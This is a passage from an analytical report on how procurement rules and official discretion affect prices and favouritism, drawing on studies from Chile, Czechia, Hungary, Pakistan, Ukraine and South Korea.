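A procedure with one quote and few checks would appeal both to an officer who wants to favour a friend's firm and to an honest officer who fears a reprimand. Either motive would lead to more contracts for small, local and familiar suppliers, since a hurried officer who needs only one quote will probably call a firm they know.

In Chile, the evidence leans towards caution as the explanation. Gerardino and colleagues surveyed 213 procurement officers in 2021, and 66% thought a reprimand from a supervisor very likely after an infraction, while fewer than 20% thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties very likely. Some 73% rated the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. The survey also counts against two other explanations. Only about 4% of officers thought an audit made them safe from another for a while, and bodies above the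 cutoff were in fact no less likely to be audited the next year. The audit took a median of five hours of officers' time, so it probably didn't leave them too busy to run auctions.

None of this rules out favouritism. The survey took place a decade after the audits, only 27% of those invited replied, and officers who steer contracts to friends would be unlikely to admit it. "Honest" also needs qualification, because real emergencies are unlikely to have become several times more common just above a secret cutoff. Some officers must have exaggerated on the form. They were gaming the audit, getting a cleaner record without running purchases better, and the public lost the benefit of competition whether or not anyone took a bribe.

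The same explanation could apply to the World Bank's borrowers. The 2003 rules added work and scrutiny to open tenders, so buyers with deadlines might have turned to closed procedures to avoid both. If buyers were steering more closed contracts to cronies, repeat winners should have become more common in those contracts. Their share instead fell from 63.2% to 58.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Foreign firms' share of closed contracts did drop, from 29.9% to 20.9%, which Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas take as a sign that well-connected local firms gained. But buyers looking for quick quotes would also tend to ask local firms. Corruption is a more plausible motive in many of these countries than in Chile, which then ranked as the 20th least corrupt of 176 countries, but warning signs alone can't show how much of the shift corruption explains.

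Officers' motives for avoiding auctions matter when choosing a remedy. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check only a sample of the steps in each auction, which would reassure cautious officers but also help anyone rigging an auction. Auditing direct contracts more often, and scrutinizing the justification for each, would discourage both groups from using them. After seeing the results, Chile's comptroller changed its policy to audit direct contracting more heavily.

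## When discretion was given back in Czechia, Hungary and Pakistan

Close auditing of auctions led Chile's officers to avoid them. Some governments have instead relaxed their rules, which makes it possible to test what the strict rules had been doing. If they had mainly been holding back favouritism, relaxing them should raise prices and bring in well-connected suppliers. Purchases should become cheaper or better if Kelman was right that such rules mostly get in officials' way.

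Giving discretion back had mixed results. Czechia and Hungary let buyers choose which firms to invite to bid for smaller contracts, and both countries show signs of favouritism. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, purchasing officers who gained freedom from the officials monitoring them paid less for goods of the same quality.

### Contracts just under 20 million crowns

Until July 2006, any firm could bid for most Czech public contracts. A new law then let public bodies invite at least five firms of their choice if a contract's estimated value was below a threshold. The threshold was 20 million crowns (about $1 million) for construction and lower for goods and services. Open auctions fell from 85% of spending to 68%.

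A public body's engineers estimate a contract's value using standard costs that nobody strictly enforces, and the estimate does not cap the price. A town hall that expects a school extension to cost 21 million crowns could estimate it at 19.9 million, invite five firms and still pay 21 million. It could also trim the project or split it in two.

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) looks for this behaviour by measuring bunching, an unusual concentration of contracts just under a threshold. The method compares the number of contracts there with the number expected without the threshold. *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (Palguta, 2016) describes the method in full.

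The researchers sorted construction contracts into bins 250,000 crowns wide and counted the contracts in each. Large contracts are rarer than small ones, so the counts should fall fairly smoothly as the value rises. The researchers then fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the three bins between 19.25 and 20 million crowns, where manipulated contracts would end up. From the curve, they estimated that those bins would normally hold about 62 contracts each, or 186 in total. The actual total was about 767, which leaves an estimated 581 extra contracts.

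The table gives the same calculation for all three types of purchase. The expected and observed counts are approximate, worked out from the published estimates.

| Type of contract | Expected just below threshold | Observed | Extra contracts | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 186 | 767 | 581 | 4.1 |
| Services | 497 | 998 | 501 | 2.0 |
| Goods | 424 | 706 | 282 | 1.7 |

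The published measure of bunching for construction is 9.35. This is the number of extra contracts in all three bins divided by the expected number in one bin, so it does not mean that there were nine times as many contracts as expected.

The 1,364 extra contracts are about 11% of those buyers awarded through the new procedure. Most of the others were probably small enough to qualify anyway. Bunching was weakest for goods, perhaps because anyone can look up the price of a computer, but it is hard to show that an estimate for a building is a million crowns too low.

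A smooth curve may be the wrong benchmark, because officials like round numbers such as 20 million. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared the same bins before and after the reform. In the last bin below the threshold, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. They prefer these estimates, which show somewhat less bunching than the smooth-curve estimates but still a lot. Construction contracts also stayed bunched just under 20 million crowns between 2007 and 2010, while building costs rose. If public bodies had just needed more projects of that size, the bunch should have moved up with inflation.

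### Who won the bunched contracts

At the time, a Czech joint-stock company could issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. No register listed the holders, so officials could in principle award contracts to firms they secretly owned.

After the reform, firms with such anonymous owners became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the threshold. Their share of all procurement spending rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%, so the increase was concentrated where buyers had an incentive to adjust the estimate. The increase was smaller and less certain for services, and there was none for goods.

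However, the threefold increase is only about three percentage points, so the vast majority of bunched contracts still went to firms with traceable owners. Some of those firms may also have been favourites, and some buyers may just have wanted a quicker procedure, but the study cannot distinguish these cases.

Just below the threshold, anonymous firms' construction prices, as a share of the estimated value, were also 8.9 percentage points higher than those of firms with traceable owners. This gap would be misleading if buyers had understated the value of anonymous firms' projects more than that of other projects. The study also had no data on quality, so the anonymous firms may have charged more because they did better work.

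Another Czech study makes that less likely. *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Baránek and Titl, 2024) found that favouritism towards politically connected firms raised prices by 6% of the estimated cost and did not improve quality. The harm was smaller where a higher level of government provided additional oversight.

The Czech government cut the construction threshold to 10 million crowns in 2012, then raised it to 50 million in 2016. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) finds that contracts continued to bunch below the threshold. Prices fell when buyers lost discretion in 2012 but did not change when they gained it in 2016. There were no gains on contracts won by politically connected firms. The lower threshold therefore seems to have saved money overall but done little about these firms, which worried its supporters most.

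### Prices and suppliers in Hungary

In 2011, Hungary let public bodies invite as few as three firms to bid on goods and services contracts with an estimated value below 25 million forints (about $90,000). *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) studied about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. Before the reform, buyers used invitation-only procedures for 3.5% of contracts. Afterwards they used them for more than half, and a large spike in the number of contracts appeared just below 25 million forints.

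Splitting projects does not seem to explain most of the spike. When Szucs added up everything that each public body bought from each firm in a year, the totals bunched in much the same way. He concludes that buyers were making their purchases smaller to control who was invited. A ministry with 30 million forints for software might buy only 25 million forints' worth, and comparing prices would not reveal that loss.

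Politically connected firms appear to have been part of the reason for the spike. For the 500 firms with the most procurement revenue, Szucs's research team checked whether owners, managers or board members had run for office or had other links to a party. The spike was larger in tenders with a bidder connected to the governing party. Szucs estimates that when such a firm took part, buyers would give up an extra 25 percentage points of contract value to gain discretion. Connected firms may have been drawn to invitation-only tenders rather than causing them. But the spike was also larger for the kinds of product that connected firms usually sell, which is harder to explain that way.

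Buyers had chosen which side of the threshold their contracts fell on, so Szucs could not measure the effect of discretion on prices and suppliers just by comparing contracts on either side. A buyer who wants to help a friend's firm has a strong reason to get under the threshold, and might well have found a way to pick a weak firm in an auction too.

Szucs estimated this sorting from the auctions that remained. A buyer with a budget of 27 million forints gives up little by dropping to 25 million, but one with 80 million would have to give up most of the purchase, so few such buyers switch. If the buyers who switch tend to choose weak firms, the average winner of the remaining auctions should improve for small contracts and hardly change for very large ones. He found roughly this pattern and used it to correct the estimates.

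The table gives his estimates of the effect of discretion, in approximate percentages with standard errors in brackets. The last column comes from a fuller model of how buyers trade contract value for discretion.

| Outcome | Simple comparison at threshold | Corrected for sorting | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price relative to estimated value | +9% (1.4) | +8% (1.4) | +6% (3.8) |
| Winning firm's productivity | −33% (6.0) | −12% (6.9) | −10% (3.8) |

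Productivity here means how much value a firm adds with given amounts of labour and capital. Szucs measured it from 2006 to 2009, before the governing party took office, so that the party's favours could not inflate the figures. Under both corrected methods, discretion appears to have raised prices and led buyers to choose less productive firms. But the price effect is statistically significant at the 5% level only in the first method, and the productivity effect only in the fuller model. The later journal version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive contractors and benefits for firms connected to the party in power.

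The drop from 33% to 12% suggests that most of the productivity gap at the threshold came from buyers who would have chosen weak firms in an open auction anyway. Some may have been incompetent. Others may have been tailoring specifications, which Szucs says is common in anecdotal accounts, and switched to invitations because that was less trouble. In that case, the reform partly moved existing favouritism from specifications to invitations, and repealing it would move some of that favouritism back.

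Szucs estimates that the actual threshold transferred about 2% of contract value from taxpayers to firms and lowered the average productivity of contractors by 1.6%. In his simulations of other thresholds, the best one for productivity was about 6 million forints, far below 25 million but above zero. A low threshold helps because the worst buyers shrink their contracts to get under it and so spend less. The simulations leave out the administrative cost of auctions, and including it would probably raise the best threshold. So they do not support an auction for every purchase, even in a country with clear signs of favouritism.

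### Purchasing officers and their monitors in Punjab

In Punjab, a purchasing officer for a public office such as a clinic or college could choose a supplier but could not pay it alone. The provincial Accountant General's office first had to check the paperwork and approve the payment, a process called pre-audit. Its staff could ask for more documents or delay a bill for months. Pre-audit was meant to limit officers' discretion, but it gave a good deal of discretion to the staff who monitored them.

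In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) report an experiment they ran with the provincial government. They randomly divided 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts into four groups. One group received more autonomy, another could earn bonuses for good value, a third received both, and the fourth carried on as before. Autonomy meant a cash balance that officers could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that monitors could demand for other purchases.

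Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the European studies. The officers who received autonomy had not asked for it, so they should not have been more corrupt or more competent than the others. The researchers also recorded detailed features of standard items such as printer paper, so they could check whether a lower price just meant a worse product.

Autonomy on its own lowered prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger for officers whose monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but helped where the monitor didn't cause these delays. This makes sense if officers can respond to a bonus only when the monitor isn't the main obstacle.

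A plausible explanation for the lower prices is that suppliers charge the government more when they expect to wait months for their money. Some may refuse to sell to it, which leaves the officer with fewer shops to choose from. An officer with cash can go to the cheapest shop.

The researchers treat delay as a sign that a monitor is not acting in the government's interest, for example because the monitor wants a bribe to approve a bill. Delay is only an indirect measure of honesty, since a monitor might also be late because the office is short of staff or checks every bill with great care. The researchers also did not assign monitors at random, so districts with slow monitors may have differed in other ways. These doubts apply to the claim about monitors' honesty, not to the 9% average effect.

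The experiment also does not show that officers with autonomy were honest. Suppose an office pays 100 for goods under pre-audit. With autonomy, the officer takes a kickback that adds 2 to the price, but suppliers no longer add 11 for late payment, so the office pays 91. In this example, pre-audit prevented some corruption, but it cost 11 to save 2. The experiment measured only the net change in price, here a fall of 9, which is what matters for the budget.

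### Why the results differ

The governments relaxed different kinds of rule. Czechia and Hungary relaxed the requirement to let any firm compete, which had limited buyers without giving much power to anyone else. Punjab relaxed a requirement to get another official's permission, which moved discretion from that official to the purchasing officer. Whether this helps depends on which of the two is more likely to misuse it. This is consistent with the Czech finding that oversight from a higher level of government reduces the cost of favouritism, since whether oversight saves or wastes money can depend on the overseer.

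The purchases also differed. Punjab's officers bought goods such as paper, whose prices are easy to compare, so an auditor could catch an officer who paid double. The Czech signs of manipulation were strongest in construction, where the value of a contract is largely a matter of opinion, and the anonymous firms made no detectable gains in goods. If Punjab had given its officers the same freedom over hospital buildings, the result might have been very different.

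The European reforms also let buyers decide whether to use their new discretion, which probably matters a great deal. Suppose every purchase costs 100 under strict rules, while with discretion an honest buyer pays 97 and a corrupt one pays 112. If all buyers have to use discretion, the government loses money only if more than one in five is corrupt. If buyers can choose, and every corrupt buyer but only half of the honest ones use it, the government loses money if more than one in nine is corrupt. Szucs's correction removes the part of the gap that comes from buyers who would have done badly in auctions too, but it assumes discretion affects every buyer in the same way.

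Evidence from Italy shows that bunching need not be harmful. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that public bodies led by appointed officials kept the values of works contracts just below the thresholds that limit discretion, while those led by elected officials did not. Fewer firms bid for the manipulated contracts, as one would expect if officials were helping their friends. But the works took less time, with fewer delays and smaller cost overruns, and the repeat contracts went to suppliers with less financial risk. When a reform moved the threshold and reduced manipulation, results got worse, especially for bodies with appointed leaders. According to VoxEU, Italy has some of the world's strictest procurement rules but ranks relatively low for procurement quality, so officials there may have had more to gain by getting around the rules.

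The Italian and Punjabi results support the view that a rule can do more harm than the corruption it prevents. The Hungarian results support the view that this depends on who holds the discretion. Carril's American estimate, in which officials acting in their agency's interests made most purchases, is consistent with both.

A government can also give officials some kinds of discretion and withhold others. Palguta and Pertold suggest that, where institutions are weak, buyers might be barred from choosing whom to invite but allowed to consider a firm's past performance when scoring bids. This would address one of Kelman's main complaints while keeping the tender open to newcomers. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the Punjab experiment, argues that pre-audit probably does more harm than good in many places, but that governments should still audit purchases rigorously afterwards. A later audit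 does not hold up a supplier's payment, so the monitor has less opportunity to demand a bribe.

VoxDev also warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to purchasing jobs. The experiment could not test this because it studied officers already in those jobs, so a permanent reform might save less than 9%. Monitoring jobs, however, could attract fewer dishonest people, since monitors would have less power to extract bribes by holding up payments.

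## Ukraine's Prozorro platform and the contracts that bypass it

Since August 2016, Ukrainian public bodies have had to run their larger tenders through Prozorro, an online auction platform, which took discretion away from purchasing officials. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, emergency rules gave much of it back by letting officials award many large contracts directly. Prozorro publishes records of both auctions and direct awards, so it is unusually easy to see how contracts bypass an auction. It is harder to tell whether the auction requirement led any officials to bypass it.

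### From notice to contract

Suppose a Ukrainian health office wants ambulances and estimates their cost at 10 million hryvnias (UAH), about $250,000. It publishes a notice on one of several private trading platforms, and a central state database copies the notice to the others. Firms can bid through any platform, and the database hides their bids until the auction. The firms then have three rounds to lower their prices, without knowing who their rivals are. Afterwards the system publishes the bidders' names, prices and documents. The office checks the lowest bidder's documents and either awards it the contract or rejects it and considers the next-lowest bidder.

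Nestulia and Bilyk (2017), in *Reform of Public Procurements in Ukraine*, describe this as the standard open tender and add that price must make up at least 70% of the weighting. They wrote for Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group that ran the central database during the pilot and still campaigns over procurement law. Much of the evidence on Prozorro comes from this group, which knows the system well but has a stake in it.

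Three-round auctions seem to save some money on large purchases. In early 2023 the government suspended them because power cuts could keep firms offline, so firms had to compete on their opening bids alone. Transparency International Ukraine's *Procurement up to UAH 500,000 does not need three-round auctions* compared the three months before the suspension with the three months after. The average gap between the buyer's estimate and the final price fell from 8.03% to 6.83%, but on purchases under UAH 500,000 it grew slightly. The comparison is only suggestive, because it had no control group and Russia was attacking the power grid at the time.

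Before Prozorro, the government published the results of large tenders mostly as PDF files and kept no central record of small purchases. Now anyone can download machine-readable data on the estimate, the bids, the winner, the dates and any complaints. Buyers also have to report direct contracts worth more than UAH 50,000. There is less data on what happens after a contract is signed, and buyers type some of it in by hand. Nestulia and Bilyk mention cases where a buyer entered a phone number instead of a price.

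### What the first evaluation could compare

The most careful before-and-after study is *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019), written for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. It compares about 52,000 Prozorro tenders with about 25,000 earlier ones, using only single-lot competitive tenders above the value at which the law required competition. The table shows its estimates after allowing for contract size, a time trend, the buyer and the type of purchase, with standard errors in brackets.

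| Outcome | Average before Prozorro | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bids | 2.8 | +0.03 (0.03) |
| Price below buyer's estimate | 9.4% | +5.3 points (0.5) |
| Days from notice to contract | 49 | −5.7 (0.7) |

Prozorro did not detectably increase the number of bids. For repairs, the most common type of purchase, the number fell by 0.23, and contracts took about three days longer to sign. The overall gains in price and speed are large compared with their standard errors, but the law changed along with the software. The new rules banned contracts priced above the buyer's estimate and tightened the time limits for tenders. When Kovalchuk and colleagues kept only contracts priced below the estimate in both periods, the price gain was no longer statistically significant.

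The study was meant to compare contracts signed just before and just after each buyer had to switch to Prozorro, which would have separated the platform's effect from slower trends. But contracts spiked right before the deadline and dropped right after it, which ruled out that comparison. The spike hints that some buyers tried to avoid the auctions, perhaps by rushing contracts through under the old rules or splitting purchases to keep them small. Buyers may also simply have paused after the deadline while their staff learned the new system.

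The most important gap is the lack of data on small purchases before Prozorro, without which nobody can check whether contracts moved below the threshold. The study also leaves out what may have been the reform's largest effect, the increase in competitive procurement. According to the Center for Global Development's *Measuring the Impact of Open Contracting* (2019), the share of procurement spending that went through competitive procedures rose from 25% in 2015 to 70% in 2017. That comparison is rough because the 2015 data cover only large contracts.

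As in Bangladesh, savings measured against the buyer's own estimate are open to doubt. Hrybanovskyi (2022), in *The Prozorro Impact*, avoided the problem by comparing the prices buyers paid for 40 standard goods, such as office paper and petrol, between September 2021 and October 2022. After allowing for the month, the quantity and the type of supplier, he found that tendered prices were 5.2% lower than prices in non-competitive purchases. Prozorro's own figures implied a similar saving of almost 6%, so padded estimates probably don't explain most of it. But buyers chose which purchases to tender, and the study ignores price increases agreed after contracts were signed.

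### Rejecting the lowest bidder

Even when an auction ranks prices correctly, the buyer can still change who wins by rejecting bids. Suppose three ambulance dealers end the auction with bids of UAH 8 million, 8.5 million and 9.8 million. If the buyer rejects the two cheaper bids over their paperwork, it pays 9.8 million, and the purchase is still recorded with three bidders and a saving of 2%. Nestulia and Bilyk report that buyers in open tenders rejected about 14% of bids in August 2016 and about 16% by the end of that year, though many of those rejections were presumably fair.

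Buyers can also tailor the specification. In 2018 the appeal board at Ukraine's Antimonopoly Committee upheld a complaint about a tender for welding electrodes. The buyer had set a combination of technical requirements an average manufacturer couldn't meet, according to Mondaq's *Discrimination In Tender Documentation*. In 2016 the National Police bought Mitsubishi Outlanders in a single lot estimated at almost UAH 960 million, and only one firm bid. The police used a defence procedure that let buyers name a particular product. Transparency International Ukraine's lawyers objected that the police should have held an open tender.

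In 2020 Ukraine limited buyers' freedom to reject bids. A buyer who finds certain faults in a bidder's papers must now give the firm 24 hours to correct them. The rule covers proof of the firm's qualifications and of its right to sign, but not, for example, a missing electronic signature. Transparency International Ukraine's *24-Hour Functionality in Prozorro* (2021) counted about 30,000 requests for corrections in roughly the first year. Firms made changes in 84% of cases, and those that did won a little over half the time. Nobody knows how many of those winners would have lost without the rule, but it probably kept some cheap bids from being rejected.

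The clearest evidence of abuse comes from coal purchases. Buyers can order coal through Prozorro Market, an electronic catalogue whose administrator checks suppliers in advance. The buyer fills in a short standard form that leaves almost no room for a tailored specification, but also attaches a draft contract written as free text.

Transparency International Ukraine's *Discrimination in coal procurement on Prozorro Market* examined a random sample of 270 coal purchases from 2024 and 2025. In 55% of them, the draft contract required documents that the buyer couldn't legally request. One buyer asked for a certificate of proficiency in Ukrainian. In 52%, the supplier had between one and 48 hours to provide the documents. About 35 allowed four hours or less, and in about half of those, bids opened around midnight.

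Buyers rejected about 55% of bids across all coal purchases in the catalogue, compared with 16.5% in open tenders for coal. One school rejected eight of nine bids and paid UAH 299,700, although the lowest offer was UAH 182,000. In sampled purchases where buyers both made unlawful demands and rejected bids, the winning bid was on average nearly 40% higher than the lowest rejected one.

Some buyers said they were protecting themselves against bad coal in midwinter, and a very cheap supplier might have failed to deliver, so the true loss may be less than 40%. But a midnight deadline doesn't seem to protect against bad coal. The usual warning sign, a low number of bidders, would have missed the problem because catalogue purchases drew an average of 6.6 bidders, compared with 2.0 for open tenders.

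The gaming seems to have moved from the specification into the draft contract. But the study has no figures from before the catalogue existed, and the group chose coal because suppliers had complained about it. For six other goods, Hrybanovskyi found catalogue prices 11.8% lower than those in non-competitive purchases.

### Staying below the threshold

Most buyers could avoid an open tender by keeping a purchase of goods or services below UAH 200,000. In the last five months of 2016, reports of direct contracts made up 51% of all lots on Prozorro and 24% of their value. Nestulia and Bilyk found 3,829 pairs of buyer and supplier whose contracts averaged between UAH 185,000 and UAH 200,000. One state coal company bought boiler equipment from a single firm in 12 lots averaging almost UAH 190,000 each. That looks like splitting purchases to stay under the threshold, but unlike the Czech studies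 of bunching, Nestulia and Bilyk didn't estimate how many pairs would have fallen in this range without a threshold.

Colombia offers a better test because its thresholds vary with each public body's budget. If contracts cluster just below the threshold in each group of bodies, a preference for round numbers can't explain it. Colombian law also bans direct contracting for four months before a presidential election. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) finds that small purchases rise by 18% during the ban, so some of the activity moves to another procedure whose threshold buyers manipulate.

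Ukraine tried to close the gap in April 2020 by requiring simplified tenders for purchases of goods and services between UAH 50,000 and UAH 200,000. Davydenko (2020), in *Simplified Procurement*, studied about 55,000 of them from the first five months. They took 25 days on average, compared with 42 for open tenders. But losing firms couldn't appeal, and about half of the tenders had no auction, generally because only one firm had bid. Just 10% of the buyers that had previously made only small purchases completed a simplified tender. Some of the others may have signed direct contracts before the rule took effect to avoid a tender, and some may have had nothing to buy in that range.

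The procedure also had the kind of drawback that worried Kelman. An agricultural college spent 18 days buying brake fluid worth UAH 80. Over a third of the simplified tenders were for purchases under UAH 50,000, for which the law generally didn't require a tender.

### Changing the contract after the auction

In *Billions Outside Prozorro* (2026), Transparency International Ukraine counted changes to signed contracts between July 2024 and September 2025. Buyers had changed 21.8% of competitive contracts, accounting for 44.7% of the value of all competitive contracts. For large direct awards, the figures were about 14% and 35%.

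This pattern would make sense if auctions moved gaming to after the contract is signed, because a supplier who won by underbidding has more to recover than one who negotiated a higher price. But the count doesn't separate price increases from harmless changes. Prozorro lists delayed funding and force majeure among the permitted grounds for an extension, and both are likely in a war. Competitive contracts may also be longer or more complicated. Someone would have to read the amendments to find out how many undid the result of an auction.

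Since September 2026, buyers have had to publish completion certificates for building contracts of UAH 10 million or more, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *A major package of changes to public procurement rules*. The certificates record what the contractor actually charged for materials, which should make construction costs easier to check.

### Direct awards worth UAH 401.7 billion

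Before the invasion, a buyer with a legal reason to skip an open tender used the negotiated procedure. There was no auction, but the buyer had to announce which firm it planned to sign with, and other firms could appeal. The war then disrupted procurement, and from March to August 2022 Prozorro had less than a quarter as many competitive lots as a year earlier, according to Transparency International Ukraine.

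That October the government issued Resolution 1178, which created a simpler form of open tender. It also replaced the negotiated procedure with direct awards, which buyers only had to report afterwards. The government has since changed the list of permitted grounds for direct awards 18 times.

Between 30 July 2024 and 30 September 2025, buyers made 257,000 direct awards above the threshold, worth UAH 401.7 billion (about $10 billion). These were about 6% of all contracts but nearly 28% of their value. The total greatly overstates how much competition buyers avoided, as Transparency International Ukraine itself stresses.

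Gas traded within the Naftogaz energy group accounts for 43.3% of the total. Since 2023, one of the group's subsidiaries has had to report the gas it buys from its parent company, and nobody expects those companies to hold an auction. Another 19.1% comes from contracts where the buyer cited a lack of competition on technical grounds. About half of that money went to registered natural monopolies, such as the only company that distributes electricity in a region.

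Another 8.1% paid for protecting critical infrastructure and energy facilities. In Ukrinform's *Infrastructure protection*, an official said the government used direct contracts for such work to speed it up. The table removes each group in turn from both the direct awards and the total contract value. The figures are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

| What remains | Direct awards (UAH billion) | Share of contract value |
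|---|---|---|
| All large direct awards | 402 | 28% |
| Without gas traded within Naftogaz | 228 | 18% |
| Also without natural monopolies | 188 | 15% |
| Also without infrastructure protection | 156 | 13% |

Excluding the protection works removes contracts for which there was an obvious wartime reason to skip a tender, but it does not show that they were honestly priced. There were also good reasons to skip a tender for some of the remaining 13%, including purchases near the front line.

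For roughly UAH 37 billion of the remainder, the buyer cited a lack of competition, but the supplier was not a registered monopoly. Some of these buyers may depend on one firm because, for example, only its programmers understand the software it built. Such dependence may be unavoidable by the time the contract is up for renewal, but the buyer could often have prevented it by demanding proper documentation at the start.

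Buyers justified about UAH 31 billion in awards as urgent. The number of urgent awards rose by around 50% between September and December, which suggests many offices were hurrying to spend their budgets before the year ended. Such haste can be expensive even without bribery. *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, a study of Ukrainian tenders, estimates that suppliers charge about 7.5% higher margins on less competitive tenders at year-end.

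Another UAH 26 billion went to direct contracts signed after tenders drew no bids. Some of those tenders were a formality, because the government makes a Naftogaz company supply gas to schools and other public bodies at a preferential price that few competitors can match. These buyers still have to hold a tender, usually get no bids, and then sign with Naftogaz. Only 8.3% of competitive gas purchases succeeded, and buyers signed nearly 8,700 direct gas contracts after failed tenders.

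### Who checks the direct awards

The State Audit Service monitored 2.73% of competitive purchases but only 0.41% of large direct awards. By value, it covered 20.9% of competitive purchases and 2.3% of direct awards. Leaving out Naftogaz's internal trades, natural monopolies and default energy suppliers raises the coverage of direct awards to only 5% by value.

In Chile, a similar imbalance was one reason officers moved away from auctions. Nobody has tested whether this happens in Ukraine, but a buyer who dislikes scrutiny has the same reason to prefer a direct award.

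Auditors found violations in 67.8% of the direct awards they monitored and 61.3% of the competitive purchases. These rates can't show which route is more corrupt, because auditors chose which purchases to monitor. One regional office concentrated on school catering, where the violation was mostly failing to publish the justification on time.

### Displacement or emergency law

The share of spending awarded without competition seems to have fallen after Prozorro became compulsory in 2016. Competitive procedures accounted for about 70% of spending in 2017 and, by Hrybanovskyi's figures, about three quarters in 2021. If auctions had driven buyers into direct awards, the uncompetitive share would probably have risen. Direct awards also existed long before Prozorro, and Ukraine used them for its 2012 European football championship contracts. The big increase in direct awards came in 2022, when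 the war began and the law changed.

A comparison with the same months of 2020 and 2021 shows roughly how much the law contributed. At that time, buyers signed contracts worth UAH 7.3 billion a month under the negotiated procedure. In 2024 and 2025, large direct awards averaged UAH 28.7 billion a month, or 16.3 billion without Naftogaz's internal trades. About 11.4 billion of that 16.3 billion was awarded on grounds that existed before the war, and 4.9 billion on grounds added since. The new grounds therefore account for a little over half of the 9 billion increase.

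Inflation and a lower threshold each explain part of the rest. The wartime rules counted purchases of goods and services as large if they were worth UAH 100,000 or more. Buyers may also have stretched the old grounds further once rivals could no longer appeal. The totals don't show whether a buyer's emergency was real or invented.

Emergency law and accounting therefore explain most of the UAH 401.7 billion. The rush of urgent awards before the end of the year suggests that some buyers exploited the exemptions. But the government had opened that route, so gaming it is displacement only if the buyers would otherwise have gamed a route that the government had closed. The rush of contracts before the 2016 deadline and the demands hidden in coal contracts are stronger hints of displacement, but neither is enough to calculate a displacement rate.

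A competitive procedure does not guarantee competition either. Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025* reports that competitive purchases made up nearly 78% of contract value that year, but only 39% of those purchases drew two or more bids. The 78% must use a different base from the 28% for direct awards.

The government has since started to close the emergency route. On 1 September 2026 it restored the negotiated procedure, including the right to appeal, and cut the list of exemptions. A buyer that claims urgency must now show that it could not have foreseen the need and did not cause it. Transparency International Ukraine notes that three exemptions for energy projects last until the end of 2026.

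This should be a better test of displacement than the launch of Prozorro, because researchers now have years of earlier data on both direct awards and small purchases. They could look for a jump in contracts just below the threshold or in claims under the remaining energy exemptions. But the government raised the thresholds on the same day, to UAH 200,000 for most purchases of goods and services and UAH 1 million in certain sectors, so some purchases will now bypass open tenders without any manipulation.

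## Bid rigging in South Korea's electronic tenders

The best-documented gaming of South Korea's electronic tenders is by bidders, who often need no help from an official, whereas in Ukraine it was mostly buyers who got around the auctions. In a note to the OECD, the Korean government put public procurement at 225.1 trillion won in 2024 (about $145 billion), or 8.8% of GDP. Public bodies handle 65% of their contracts through KONEPS, the national e-procurement system, which opened in 2002. Including the systems that some large bodies run themselves brings the share to 96%.

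### A reference price drawn by lot

A firm registers with KONEPS, obtains a digital certificate that serves as its signature, and submits its price online. For many contracts, the buyer follows a rule called qualified evaluation. It starts with the lowest bidder, scores each firm on its price and its ability to do the work, and takes the first one that reaches a pass mark. A very low price fails, so in practice there is a price floor, set at a fixed percentage of a reference price.

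An official who knew the reference price in advance could sell it to a favoured firm, which would then bid just above the floor. The Korean system avoids this by leaving the price partly to chance. The blogger lee-v, who writes about Korean tenders, explains the procedure with an example, scaled down here to a contract with a published base amount of 1 billion won. The buyer generates 15 preliminary prices within 2% of that amount, between 980 and 1,020 million. Each bidder picks some of them by number, without seeing the prices. The system averages the four picked most often. If those are 980, 990, 1,000 and 1,010 million, the reference price is 995 million. With a floor of 87.745% of the reference price, any bid below about 873.1 million is excluded.

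If the 15 prices are evenly spread and the four are effectively random, the floor will land within 10 million won of 877 million about 19 times in 20. Every competent bidder can work this out and will aim for the same narrow band. A firm that could do the job for 700 million has hardly any advantage over one that needs 850 million, because a bid of 800 million cannot win.

The draw is older than KONEPS. The finance ministry (재정경제부) complained in *정부조달의 효율성 제고 및 입찰담합방지 등을 위해 정부계약제도를 대폭적으로 개편* (1999) that the draw had turned tenders for small works into a lottery and led firms to rely on luck. At that time, the lowest bid above 90% of the reference price won. The ministry switched those tenders to qualified evaluation, but price still made up as much as 80% of the marks for the smallest works, so luck probably still mattered a great deal.

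### Two firms with one owner

When a tender's price floor is random, submitting more bids can raise the chance of winning, like buying more lottery tickets. Suppose the floor on a small contract is equally likely to be 87, 88 or 89 million won, the lowest bid at or above it wins, and a single rival bids 88 million. The table shows who wins at each floor, assuming that both sides can do the work and that the system settles ties by lot.

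| Owner's bids | Floor 87 | Floor 88 | Floor 89 | Owner's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | Owner | Rival | Nobody | 1/3 |
| 88 | Tie | Tie | Nobody | 1/3 |
| 89 | Rival | Rival | Owner | 1/3 |
| 87 and 89, through two firms | Owner | Rival | Owner | 2/3 |

An owner with one firm has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the bid, and a second firm doubles that chance. If the owner would otherwise have bid 89, the extra win comes from the rival, but if the owner would have bid 87 or 88, it comes from a tender that would have failed. The government does not necessarily pay more, since every winning price is still close to the floor. In a tender with many bidders, the extra wins would come mostly from rivals, and a better firm might decide that bidding isn't worth the trouble at those odds.

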